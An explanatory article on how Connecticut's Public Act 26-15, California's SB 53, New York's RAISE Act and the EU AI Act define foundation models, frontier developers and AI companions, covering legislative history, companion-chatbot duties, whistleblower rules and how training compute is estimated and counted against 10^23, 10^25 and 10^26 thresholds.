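# How AI laws define foundation models, frontier developers and AI companions, and the compliance problems that follow

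## What the three definitions decide, and the Connecticut law that contains them all

Statutes on artificial intelligence usually begin with definitions, which determine whom the rest of the law binds. A rule that "no frontier developer shall" adopt a certain policy, for example, applies to every person who meets the definition of a frontier developer and nobody else. In recent AI laws, three groups of terms mostly determine who is covered. A foundation model (in European Union law, a general-purpose AI model) is trained on broad data and usable for many different tasks. A frontier developer is a person who trains such a model with an exceptional amount of computing power, and a large frontier developer also has high revenue. An AI companion is a chatbot that can keep up something like a human relationship with its user. The duties attached to it fall on its operator, the person who offers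 it to users.

A definition that is too narrow leaves out companies the law should cover. For example, a law based only on computing power would miss a company that builds a dangerous model with little of it. If the definition is too broad, the law applies to businesses it was never aimed at, such as a shop that has to write a suicide-prevention protocol for a website chatbot that handles returns. Companies also have to classify themselves before any court has interpreted the statute, so an unpredictable definition burdens even those it turns out not to cover.

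### Some technical background

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. During training, software sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on a mass of examples, scoring the results and adjusting the weights slightly. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually much shorter, on material chosen to make it better at some task or change how it behaves.

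Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold in American frontier laws is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach it, while 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. Distillation complicates any law that relies on this threshold, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs and give it much of the same ability with far less compute.

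A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A chatbot "remembers" because the surrounding software stores past exchanges, or notes on them, and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. Not every product has this feature, and users can often switch it off, so any legal test of whether an AI companion sustains a lasting relationship depends partly on software settings.

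### From Senate Bill 5 to Public Act 26-15

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) uses all three groups of terms. It began as Senate Bill 5 and is now Public Act 26-15. Most of its 74 pages cover other subjects, including AI subscriptions, automated hiring decisions and social media feeds for minors. The frontier rules are in section 2, and the companion rules are in sections 4 to 6.

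The text went through three main versions under the same title, so criticism of one does not necessarily apply to the next. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's bill history, the General Law Committee drafted the bill on 25 February 2026 and held its public hearing on 4 March. This raised bill, printed as Committee Bill No. 5, defined a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship through three listed behaviours. It set penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation of the general companion duties and up to $25,000 for each violation of the rules on minors. Users, or the parents of minors, could also sue over those rules.

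On 16 March the committee voted 21 to 0 for a substitute, printed on 2 April as File No. 338. The substitute kept the money penalties and gave private claimants three years to sue, up from one in the raised bill. It also dropped the three behaviours, so nearly any model that simulates human conversation in natural language would count as a companion unless an exclusion applied. Twelve days before the vote, industry witnesses had complained that the raised bill's narrower definition was too broad.

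The Connecticut General Assembly's Senate Amendment "A" of 21 April struck everything after the enacting clause of File 338 and supplied the text that became law. The Senate adopted the amendment and passed the bill the same day, and the House followed on 1 May. The votes were 32 to 4 and 131 to 17, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026), which also reported that Governor Ned Lamont had threatened to veto earlier attempts at AI regulation. He signed this bill on 27 May, sixteen days after it received its public-act number.

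### What each term triggers

Section 2 uses the term "foundation model" to define a frontier developer, which is, in short, a person doing business in Connecticut who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, or intends to. The term imposes no duty by itself, so a university that trains a modest foundation model has no duties under the section.

The whistleblower rules have applied to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, since 1 October 2026. A developer cannot have a policy or contract that lets it punish an employee for conduct that Connecticut's general whistleblower statute already protects, such as reporting suspected illegal conduct to the authorities. The rules give further protection to "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing a short list of grave risks, including theft of model weights that leads to injury or property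 loss, and a deadly loss of control over a model. The developer's rules cannot allow retaliation against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that a reported issue reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

The law defines that last phrase narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model either gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or commits a cyberattack or one of several serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. An engineer on a product team with no responsibility for the listed risks has only the general whistleblower protection. Developers must tell covered employees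 about their rights, either through workplace notices, with additional notice for new and remote staff, or through a written notice that each employee acknowledges every year.

Large frontier developers, those whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the last calendar year, must also have a "reasonable internal process" in place by 1 January 2027. It must let covered employees report such dangers anonymously and hear what the company is doing about them. Officers and directors must see the reports and updates at least quarterly, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not see that report. The raised bill would also have required the company to investigate each report, update the employee monthly and "immediately take action to eliminate" any danger it found, but the Senate removed these requirements.

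The penalty for breaking section 2 is at most $1,000 per violation, or two millionths of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The Attorney General can also seek an injunction, which stays in force during an appeal, and the state can recover its legal costs if it wins. These could hurt a developer more than the penalty. With penalties this low, misclassification is cheap. A firm that wrongly thinks it is a frontier developer will revise some contracts and put up a notice. Wrongly assuming it is exempt seems the worse mistake, because its safety staff may then go without the protection the law intended for them.

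Companion operators' duties start on 1 January 2027 and constrain the product more. A companion must have a protocol that uses evidence-based methods to detect users who clearly express a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. The protocol must prevent the companion from encouraging any of these and refer such users to help, including the 988 crisis line. If a user expresses the risk again after a referral, the companion must refer them to mental health services, consistent with clinical best practice. The operator must publish the protocol on its website and take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human.

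If a reasonable person would mistake the companion for a human, the operator must also give notice that it is not one. A permanent written notice on the screen is enough. Otherwise, the operator must give the notice at the start of the first interaction in any 24-hour period and then, during continuous use, at least every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

An operator has further duties when it knows, or has reason to believe, that a user is under eighteen. It must offer tools for managing screen time and account settings. It must also have measures, at least up to industry standards, to prevent romantic or sexual interaction, encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating, and several listed manipulative techniques for prolonging the conversation, such as feigning loneliness when the user tries to leave. IBTimes UK described the law as barring providers from offering minors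 any chatbot capable of sexually explicit interaction. That description matches the raised bill and File 338, which would have prohibited offering minors a chatbot that was foreseeably capable of such interaction. The enacted law requires preventive measures instead, and an operator that has them may serve minors.

A breach of the companion duties counts as an unfair trade practice, and only the Attorney General can enforce it. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) lists penalties under the state's unfair trade practices law of up to $5,000 for a wilful violation and up to $25,000 for violating a restraining order. Under the raised bill, thirty days without a crisis protocol could have cost $450,000 for a single violation. The cost now depends on how a court counts violations, because the companion sections do not specify whether each day, user or conversation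 is a separate one. The section on protocols and notices expressly rules out private suits. The section on minors leaves a small gap, because it makes the Attorney General the sole enforcer without expressly excluding such suits.

### The complaint that the terms are too vague

On the day of the hearing, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) wrote to the committee to oppose the bill. It called the frontier terms "broad, imprecise" and the companion definition "open-ended, subjective". It argued that the frontier terms would cover customer service chat, workplace software, educational platforms and accessibility tools, and that the companion definition could cover support chatbots, productivity tools with a conversational interface and wellness apps. It also argued that providers, unsure whether the law applied to them and facing large penalties, would limit features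 or withdraw services.

The part of this charge about frontier developers is weak. A customer service tool may run on a foundation model, but a company becomes a frontier developer only by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, not by using one. A numerical threshold is about as precise as a statute can be, although counting the operations may be less exact. The letter's fourth example of a vague term, "reasonable internal process", is vague, but it describes a duty of large frontier developers and doesn't extend the law to any more companies.

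The raised bill defined a frontier developer as someone who trains a "frontier model" but never defined that term, a problem CCIA did not point out. The enacted version uses "foundation model" in that definition instead, but its definition of catastrophic risk still uses the undefined "frontier model".

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), which summarises the committee hearing, records that Vahid Behzadan of the Connecticut AI Alliance wanted "frontier developer" refined so that it would not accidentally cover academic researchers or small startups. The Alliance, a consortium of colleges and partner organisations, supported the bill. Witnesses from Connecticut Voices for Children, by contrast, thought the bar for catastrophic risk was extremely high and asked for more risk tiers, modelled on the EU's AI Act.

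CCIA had a better case on companions, but overstated it. The raised bill already excluded systems that a business used solely for customer service or employee productivity. It did not clearly exclude a wellness app that asks about a user's goals, and words like "solely" and "primarily designed" leave room for argument about products that do several things.

CCIA's letter addressed the raised bill, only parts of which changed before enactment. The definitions of foundation model, frontier developer and large frontier developer are almost word for word the same, so CCIA's objection to them applies as much as it did before. The companion definition was rewritten. It now covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship, with seven exclusions, several of them for the kinds of product CCIA had named. The act also drops the large penalties that CCIA feared. An argument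 against the companion provisions, which are in force from January 2027, therefore has to address the new wording rather than rely on the letter.

Other legislatures use the same or neighbouring terms, on different timetables.

| Law or bill | Main terms | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 (Senate Bill 5) | Foundation model; frontier developer; large frontier developer; artificial intelligence companion | Signed 27 May 2026; whistleblower rules from 1 October 2026; internal reporting process and companion rules from 1 January 2027 |
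| California, Senate Bill 53 | Foundation model; frontier model; frontier developer; large frontier developer | Signed September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 |
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Companion chatbot; operator | Signed October 2025; in force 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier model; large frontier developer | Signed December 2025, amended 2026; in force 1 January 2027 |
| New York, AI companion law | AI companion; operator | In force 5 November 2025 |
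| European Union, AI Act | General-purpose AI model; general-purpose AI model with systemic risk | In force 1 August 2024; duties for these models from 2 August 2025 |
| United States, GUARD Act (federal bill) | AI companion | Introduced October 2025 |

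## When a model counts as a foundation or general-purpose model

A model that can draft a letter, fix a spreadsheet formula and translate a recipe is clearly general, unlike a program that only plays chess. American statutes express this difference in three short phrases, none of which includes a number. The European Union's definition is longer and also has no number, but the European Commission has since supplied one.

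### The American test

California's Senate Bill 53 sets three conditions for a foundation model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws. The developer must have trained the model on a "broad data set" and designed it for "generality of output", and it must be possible to adapt the model to a "wide range of distinctive tasks". Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 uses the same three phrases. It also requires that the system vary in its level of autonomy and be able to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments, two conditions that California puts in a separate definition of an AI model. Nearly all machine-learning software can make such inferences, and a developer is unlikely to escape the law by arguing about autonomy, so in practice the three shared phrases determine which models count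 as foundation models.

Neither statute specifies how broad a "broad data set" must be. A copy of much of the public web would qualify on any reading, while ten thousand chest X-rays from one hospital would not. The recordings used to train a speech recogniser are harder to classify. They may cover fifty languages and a wide range of speakers but contain only speech, and the statutes don't specify whether breadth means many subjects or many kinds of data.

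"Designed for generality of output" refers to the developer's purpose. The evidence would be design documents, marketing and the choice of training material. The developer holds most of this evidence and can shape some of it. A company could call a model a coding assistant and argue that it was not designed for generality, even though it answers questions about anything. A court would probably look past the label.

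The third phrase covers what a model could be adapted to do. It doesn't specify how many tasks the model must be adaptable to, how well it must perform them, or how much work the adaptation may take. Engineers can retrain many neural networks for new tasks, so on a broad reading the third phrase excludes very little, and the second phrase mostly determines which models the definition leaves out.

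*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of downstream tasks. Such training generally uses self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 then defined a "dual-use foundation model". It kept the broad data and self-supervision, and added that the model must have at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and perform well at tasks that pose serious security risks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

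The state laws keep the Stanford idea but drop the parameter count. The only number they use is 10^26 operations, which was the order's reporting threshold, and it appears in their definitions of a frontier model or frontier developer. The phrase "wide range of distinctive tasks" also appears in the recitals of the EU's AI Act, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, so the American test seems to have a European source as well.

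### The European definition and its number

Article 3(63) of the AI Act covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into many different downstream systems or applications. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The word "displays" refers to how the model behaves, whereas the American phrase "designed for" refers to what the developer intended. If a developer set out to build a narrow tool but the result could perform a wide range of tasks, the European definition would clearly cover it and the American one might not. The Act also requires the model to perform tasks "competently" but has no test for this.

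The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) give an indicative criterion. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This compute threshold is a thousandth of the American frontier threshold and a hundredth of the 10^25 operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

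The Commission acknowledged that the statutory definition gives providers no specific criteria to check, but it thought a complete list of capabilities and tasks would be unworkable. It chose compute because this single figure rises with both the size of a model and the amount of training data. It called compute an imperfect proxy and said it might later use benchmarks (standardised tests of what models can do). It gave language special treatment because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it believed no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities.

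The figure comes from recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. To convert this size into compute, the Commission estimated the compute used to train eight unnamed models of roughly that size and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. The conversion is imprecise. One of the eight, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, is well above the recital's size but falls below the compute threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Providers could classify either model differently depending on whether they relied on the recital or the guidelines.

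The compute threshold also rose during drafting. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, gives the draft figure as 10^22 operations. A model that met that threshold and could generate text or images would have been presumed to be general-purpose, unless shown otherwise. The European Commission explained the tenfold increase in a footnote. Several of its original reference models had used less than 10^23 operations, but academic groups and non-profit bodies had trained them purely for research, and the Commission considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This is a sensible reason for deciding who should bear the duties, but it has little to do with how general the models are.

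Nor does the criterion settle every case. A model above the line is outside the definition if, exceptionally, it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, and a model below the line is inside if it exceptionally has both qualities. The guidelines give one example of a model in scope, trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 operations, and nine examples out of scope. Three of the nine fail the criterion anyway:

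- a text model trained with 10^22 operations that cannot do a wide range of tasks
- a model that only plays chess or video games
- a model of weather or physical systems

The other six meet the criterion, and the Commission excludes them only because they do a narrow set of things: transcribing speech, generating speech from text, sharpening images, filling in missing parts of images, composing songs from prompts and lyrics, and making sound effects. So in most of the worked exclusions, the number alone would wrongly classify the model as general-purpose, and the Commission corrects this by judging the model too narrow. The two image examples are also odd because the criterion mentions turning *text* into images, yet the Commission treats a model that only sharpens an existing picture as meeting it.

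The compute threshold is still useful. A company that trains an ordinary text model with 10^24 operations can be fairly sure that it is covered, which it could not have determined from Article 3(63) alone. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about specialised models, for which the guidelines don't specify how many tasks are too many for a "narrow set".

### Four models under both tests

The following results apply the statutory words and the guidelines to four typical models. No court or regulator has ruled on any of them.

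| Model | American "foundation model" | EU "general-purpose AI model" |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model, trained on web text with more than 10^24 operations | Yes | Yes |
| Small open-weight language model, one billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens | Yes | Probably not |
| Speech transcriber, trained with 10^24 operations | Probably not | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Protein model, trained on protein sequences | Doubtful | Probably not |

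The large language model is the case that both definitions were written for, and it needs no discussion.

The small language model, whose weights anyone can download, meets the American test, which has no minimum size. Its training data are broad, its developer meant it to produce text on any subject, and users fine-tune such models for many purposes. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, roughly an eighth of the European figure. It would therefore be a general-purpose model in the EU only under the exception for unusually capable small models. That exception could matter more as small models improve, particularly through distillation, because the guidelines let a developer leave out the compute used to train the larger parent model. Publishing the weights makes no difference to either definition, although a free and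 open-source licence can relieve an EU provider of some documentation duties.

A model that only transcribes speech should not count as a foundation model under the American definition. Its training data may be broad, but its developer designed it to produce one kind of output, a transcript. An opponent could still object that a transcript may be about anything. The European answer is firmer, because the Commission itself gives a transcription model trained with 10^24 operations as an example of a model that is not general-purpose. If the developer adds translation, summaries and answers to questions about the recording, the transcriber becomes a general-purpose model at some point, but neither text defines that point.

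The protein model is the hardest of the four to classify. It is trained on sequences from thousands of species and may help scientists predict a protein's structure, estimate the effect of a mutation or design a new enzyme. Biologists often call such systems foundation models. Its training data are broad within biology, and it can be adapted to several distinct scientific tasks, but it outputs only proteins or predictions about them, so it has "generality of output" only in a strained sense. It fails the criterion in the EU guidelines because it does not generate language, images or video. The closest example in the guidelines is a model of weather or physical systems, which they exclude. A model trained on scientific text as well as proteins, and able to discuss both, could be classified differently.

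Connecticut and California apply their frontier laws' compute thresholds only to foundation models. A protein model that fails the generality test therefore stays outside those thresholds however much computing power its developer uses, even though both laws count help with biological weapons as a catastrophic harm. Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but the two state laws have no equivalent. The gap is theoretical as long as no specialised biology model comes near 10^26 operations, but changing the compute threshold would not close it because it results from the generality test.

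### Whether the term covers customer service and productivity tools

CCIA complained that the frontier terms would cover everyday tools such as customer service chat, workplace software and automated moderation. The complaint is partly right if it is applied only to the definition of a foundation model. That definition begins with "any engineered or machine-based system", and a finished product is also a system. An office assistant that drafts, summarises, calculates and answers questions on any topic could meet all three conditions, at least if "trained" covers the training of the model inside it.

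The other examples fit less well. A retailer's returns chatbot usually runs on a foundation model, but the retailer designed the chatbot to handle returns. A moderation tool that labels posts as acceptable or abusive has very little generality of output. Accessibility technology often does a single task, such as transcribing speech or reading a screen aloud. Educational platforms vary, and one that offers an open-ended tutor on every subject would be closer to the office assistant.

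Section 2 binds only frontier developers, so even a tool that met the definition would bring its maker no duties under that section. The same was true of the raised bill before the Connecticut General Assembly on the day of the letter. CCIA also complained that the bill treated very different technologies as functionally equivalent, but section 2 regulates how developers treat their staff, not those technologies.

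The Consumer Technology Association named customer service chatbots, productivity applications and voice assistants in its own letter on the bill, but it was objecting to the companion provisions. The objection fits those provisions better because they put duties on products.

The term "foundation model" still has some minor effects on its own. Connecticut's list of "covered employees" includes staff who manage the risk of harmful theft of a foundation model's weights. At a frontier developer, an engineer who guards a small language model could therefore have the extra whistleblower protection, while a colleague who does the same job for a protein model might not.

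Under California's law, a risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". If the only other public source is a rival's chatbot, a developer may have to know whether that chatbot runs on a foundation model, because the exclusion does not apply if it does. Connecticut's version says "other than *the* foundation model", which seems to let a rival's model count as a public source. The change from "a" to "the" may be accidental.

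### Laws in which the bare term carries duties

The vagueness of the generality test matters most where classifying a model is enough to impose duties on its developer, as it most clearly is under the AI Act. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, whatever its revenue, must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the open-source exemption applies. A small firm can therefore owe legal duties just because its model displays "significant generality", which explains why the Commission put so much effort into setting a numerical threshold.

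Misjudging whether a model is general-purpose has recently become more serious because the European Commission can now fine providers that fail to meet their duties. According to the Commission's page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, those duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released after that date, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines will guide enforcement but are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 10^23 figure is therefore the Commission's starting point for classifying a model, and a court could reach a different conclusion.

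American legislators have tried similar drafting. Senate Bill 2, which the Connecticut General Assembly (2024) considered two years before the present act, defined a "developer" as anyone doing business in the state who develops, or intentionally and substantially modifies, a general-purpose AI model, a generative AI system or a high-risk AI system. The definition had no compute threshold, so a duty on developers of general-purpose models could have applied to a start-up with one small language model. In Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for companies' disclosures about their foundation models, including training data. Neither bill became law. CCIA's objection to the breadth of the term would have been stronger against bills like these.

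Section 15 of Public Act 26-15, which took effect on 1 October 2026, avoids the problem by regulating synthetic content without using the term "foundation model". It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use and that has more than one million users a month. These providers must embed data about origin in AI-made images, audio and video. The section defines a generative AI system by its output, as technology that uses machine learning to generate images, audio or video. An image generator with two million users a month is therefore covered however narrow it is, unless its only use is upscaling, noise reduction or compression. The definition also includes "any system utilizing deep learning", which read alone would cover a spam filter. Even so, a company can count its users and can usually tell whether its product generates images, audio or video.

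California may eventually regulate foundation models more broadly. In the findings that open Senate Bill 53, the legislature wrote that foundation models developed by smaller companies, or that are behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. For now, the law encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report safety incidents involving their foundation models that are not frontier models. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. It does not require a review of the definition of "foundation model", although that is the least measurable of the four terms.

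Section 18 of Connecticut's act contains a second definition, of a "general-purpose artificial intelligence model". It closely follows the European wording, including "significant generality" and the exclusion for research before release. The act uses this definition only to instruct a working group to propose legislation regulating the use of such models. If the group adopts the definition without a numerical threshold like the European Commission's, the developer of a billion-parameter model in Connecticut would have to decide for itself how much generality is significant.

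## How training compute is counted against a threshold

Developers have to estimate how many operations went into a model, because data centres have no meter that counts them. The two common methods are to calculate the number from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission describes both in an annex to its 2025 guidelines.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

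The first method multiplies three numbers:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. "Active" parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. A dense model uses all of its parameters, but many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of them.

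For example, a model has 400 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens. Its pre-training, the long first run on a large amount of general data, takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 28% below the American threshold of 10^26. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and further training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If this stage takes 3.5 × 10^25 operations, the total is 1.07 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold.

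Using total parameters instead of active ones can make the estimate too high. If this model had two trillion parameters in total, using that total in the formula would give 3.6 × 10^26 for pre-training, five times too much. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for some dense models, in which the two counts are the same. Repeated data count each time the model is trained on them. One of the Commission's reference models was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion training tokens. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, which is minor for short passages but can be substantial for very long ones.

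The second method needs no knowledge of the model:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can theoretically perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. It is always well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second perform a total of 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, they reach 10^26 operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

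This method's main weakness is its sensitivity to utilisation. Over the same 29 days, the chips would perform about 8.8 × 10^25 operations at 35% utilisation, which is under the threshold, and 1.1 × 10^26 at 45%, which is over it. A developer can measure utilisation from its own logs, but an outsider has to assume a figure. The Commission assumed 50% for two of its eight reference models. For one of them, which took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, this gave 6.5 × 10^23 operations, whereas 40% would have given about 5.3 × 10^23.

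### What each law counts

California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". In AGORA's copy of the statute, the count "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. Without this rule, the developer in the example above could have counted only the 7.2 × 10^25 operations used in pre-training and stayed under the threshold.

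New York's final RAISE Act uses the same threshold. It also counts later training and fine-tuning together with the original run, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Connecticut's counting rule is part of its definition of a frontier developer and covers the same kinds of training as California's. The rule counts modifications that "such person" applies to an earlier model, which raises the question of whose compute counts when one company modifies another's model.

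Because later training counts, a model can cross the threshold after its release. Suppose the developer in the example had released the model after 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, when its total was 9.2 × 10^25. An update using another 1.5 × 10^25 would bring the total to 1.07 × 10^26, above the threshold. Developers therefore need to keep a running total for each model. In its guide to the California law, the law firm Nelson Mullins Riley & Scarborough advises companies to catalogue every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute of each.

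The European Union's threshold is ten times lower than the American one and creates only a presumption. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which would make it a model with systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The American laws have neither procedure, so the count determines whether a model is covered.

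According to a recital of the AI Act, the European count covers work meant to make a model more capable "prior to deployment", for example pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. "Prior to deployment" suggests that the count stops at release, but the European Commission takes a broader view. In its guidelines, it treats everything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts, including work after release, as part of the same model's life, and it tells providers to monitor compute throughout.

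This could put a developer that makes several products from one pre-trained model above the European threshold, even if no single product exceeds it. Suppose pre-training took 7.2 × 10^24 operations and the developer then trained a coding version and a medical version with 2 × 10^24 each. Each version took 9.2 × 10^24 operations in total, which is below the threshold. If both versions count as the same model, as the guidelines seem to imply, the total is 1.12 × 10^25, which is above it. The guidelines don't specify whether to add the training compute of the two versions together.

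The Commission also counts compute differently at its two thresholds. For the 10^23 criterion, which helps to identify general-purpose models, only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts. For the 10^25 presumption, the provider should as a general rule include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Compute used to generate training data can therefore count toward the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

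### Compute that may or may not count

The American statutes name the main stages of training but do not specify the details. The Commission's guidelines cover more of those details, but only under EU law. An American court could find the guidelines persuasive but would not have to follow them.

| Compute | California, New York and Connecticut | Commission's guidelines, for the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
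| Answers the model generates during reinforcement learning | Probably counts as part of reinforcement learning | No specific rule; the general rule suggests that it counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stay private | No rule | Counts, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible | No rule | Need not count |
| Failed experiments | No rule | Need not count if they help only through what staff learn |
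| Earlier training of models merged into a new one | No rule | Counts |
| Training a reward model, or the parent model in distillation | No rule | Need not count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No rule | Need not count |
| Low-precision operations | Count in full, on a plain reading | Count in full |

Some of these items are large enough to change whether a model crosses a threshold. During reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, and then learns from them, which takes about six. If it learns from each attempt once, generation accounts for a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute. In the worked example, that is about 0.9 × 10^25 of the 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Leaving it out would reduce the model's total to 9.8 × 10^25, just under the American threshold.

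A developer would struggle to defend leaving out the compute used to generate attempts, because the model learns from those attempts and generating them is part of reinforcement learning in any ordinary sense. The European position is less explicit, but the general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It is less clear whether the compute used to score the attempts counts. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model, the separate model that often does the scoring, but they don't mention the compute used to run it.

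Generating synthetic data, which is training material written by another model, can take even more compute. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model writes 50 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best five trillion. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the European threshold. Under the guidelines, all of it counts if the data stay private, because the developer had to generate the discarded text to find the good text. If the data are publicly accessible, none of it has to count, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public material. A developer just above the threshold could in principle get below it by publishing its synthetic data.

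American law leaves open whether the compute used to generate synthetic training data counts toward a threshold. A literal reader would exclude it, because generating data isn't part of the training run and doesn't modify an existing model. But neither "shall include" in California's rule nor "inclusive of" in Connecticut's limits the count to the listed stages, so an attorney general could argue that a model was trained "using" the compute that produced its training data.

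Failed runs are easier to account for, at least when nothing from them survives. If a developer abandons a run and starts again from scratch, the lost compute contributed nothing to the final model except perhaps some lessons for the engineers. A crash in the middle of a run is harder to account for, because the engineers usually go back to the last saved copy and repeat the steps they lost. The original steps updated the parameters, but those updates are gone. An estimate from tokens will normally leave out the compute used for the original steps, while an estimate from chip-hours will include it unless someone subtracts it. Neither the statutes nor the guidelines deal with this directly.

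The two methods can also differ over repeated calculations. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and compute them again when needed, which can increase the number of operations the chips perform by as much as a third. In the example, an increase of a third would raise pre-training from 7.2 × 10^25 operations to 9.6 × 10^25. The Commission lets providers leave the repeated operations out of the count. The American statutes count operations used to train the model, and the chips perform the repeated operations for that purpose.

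A developer can make a new model by averaging the parameters of existing ones, which takes almost no compute. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the original models counts toward the merged model, so merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25. Adding the figures makes sense if the two models share no training. If both were built from the same pre-trained model, which took 5 × 10^24 operations, addition counts those operations twice, and the actual total is only 7 × 10^24. The guidelines give no rule for this case, although counting the same operations twice would be hard to justify.

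Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Chips work faster with fewer bits, and an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, and the American statutes contain no weighting either, so switching to 8-bit training does not lower a developer's count. Anyone estimating compute from chip-hours has to use the chip's peak speed at the precision the developer used, or the result may be wrong by a factor of two. The American laws also count integer operations, whereas the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. A developer that managed to train a large model in integer arithmetic could therefore argue that those operations do not count towards the AI Act's threshold.

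### Which models exceed each line

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training compute, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 operations. They include GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10^25 and GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch could not confidently rule out another 22. Only two models have estimates above 10^26. Epoch rates its estimate for xAI's Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, as high-precision. It calls its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26, speculative and says the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

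The newest models on this list date from around mid-2025, so the list is best read as a minimum. Developers have since released many larger and more capable models, some of which have very likely passed 10^26.

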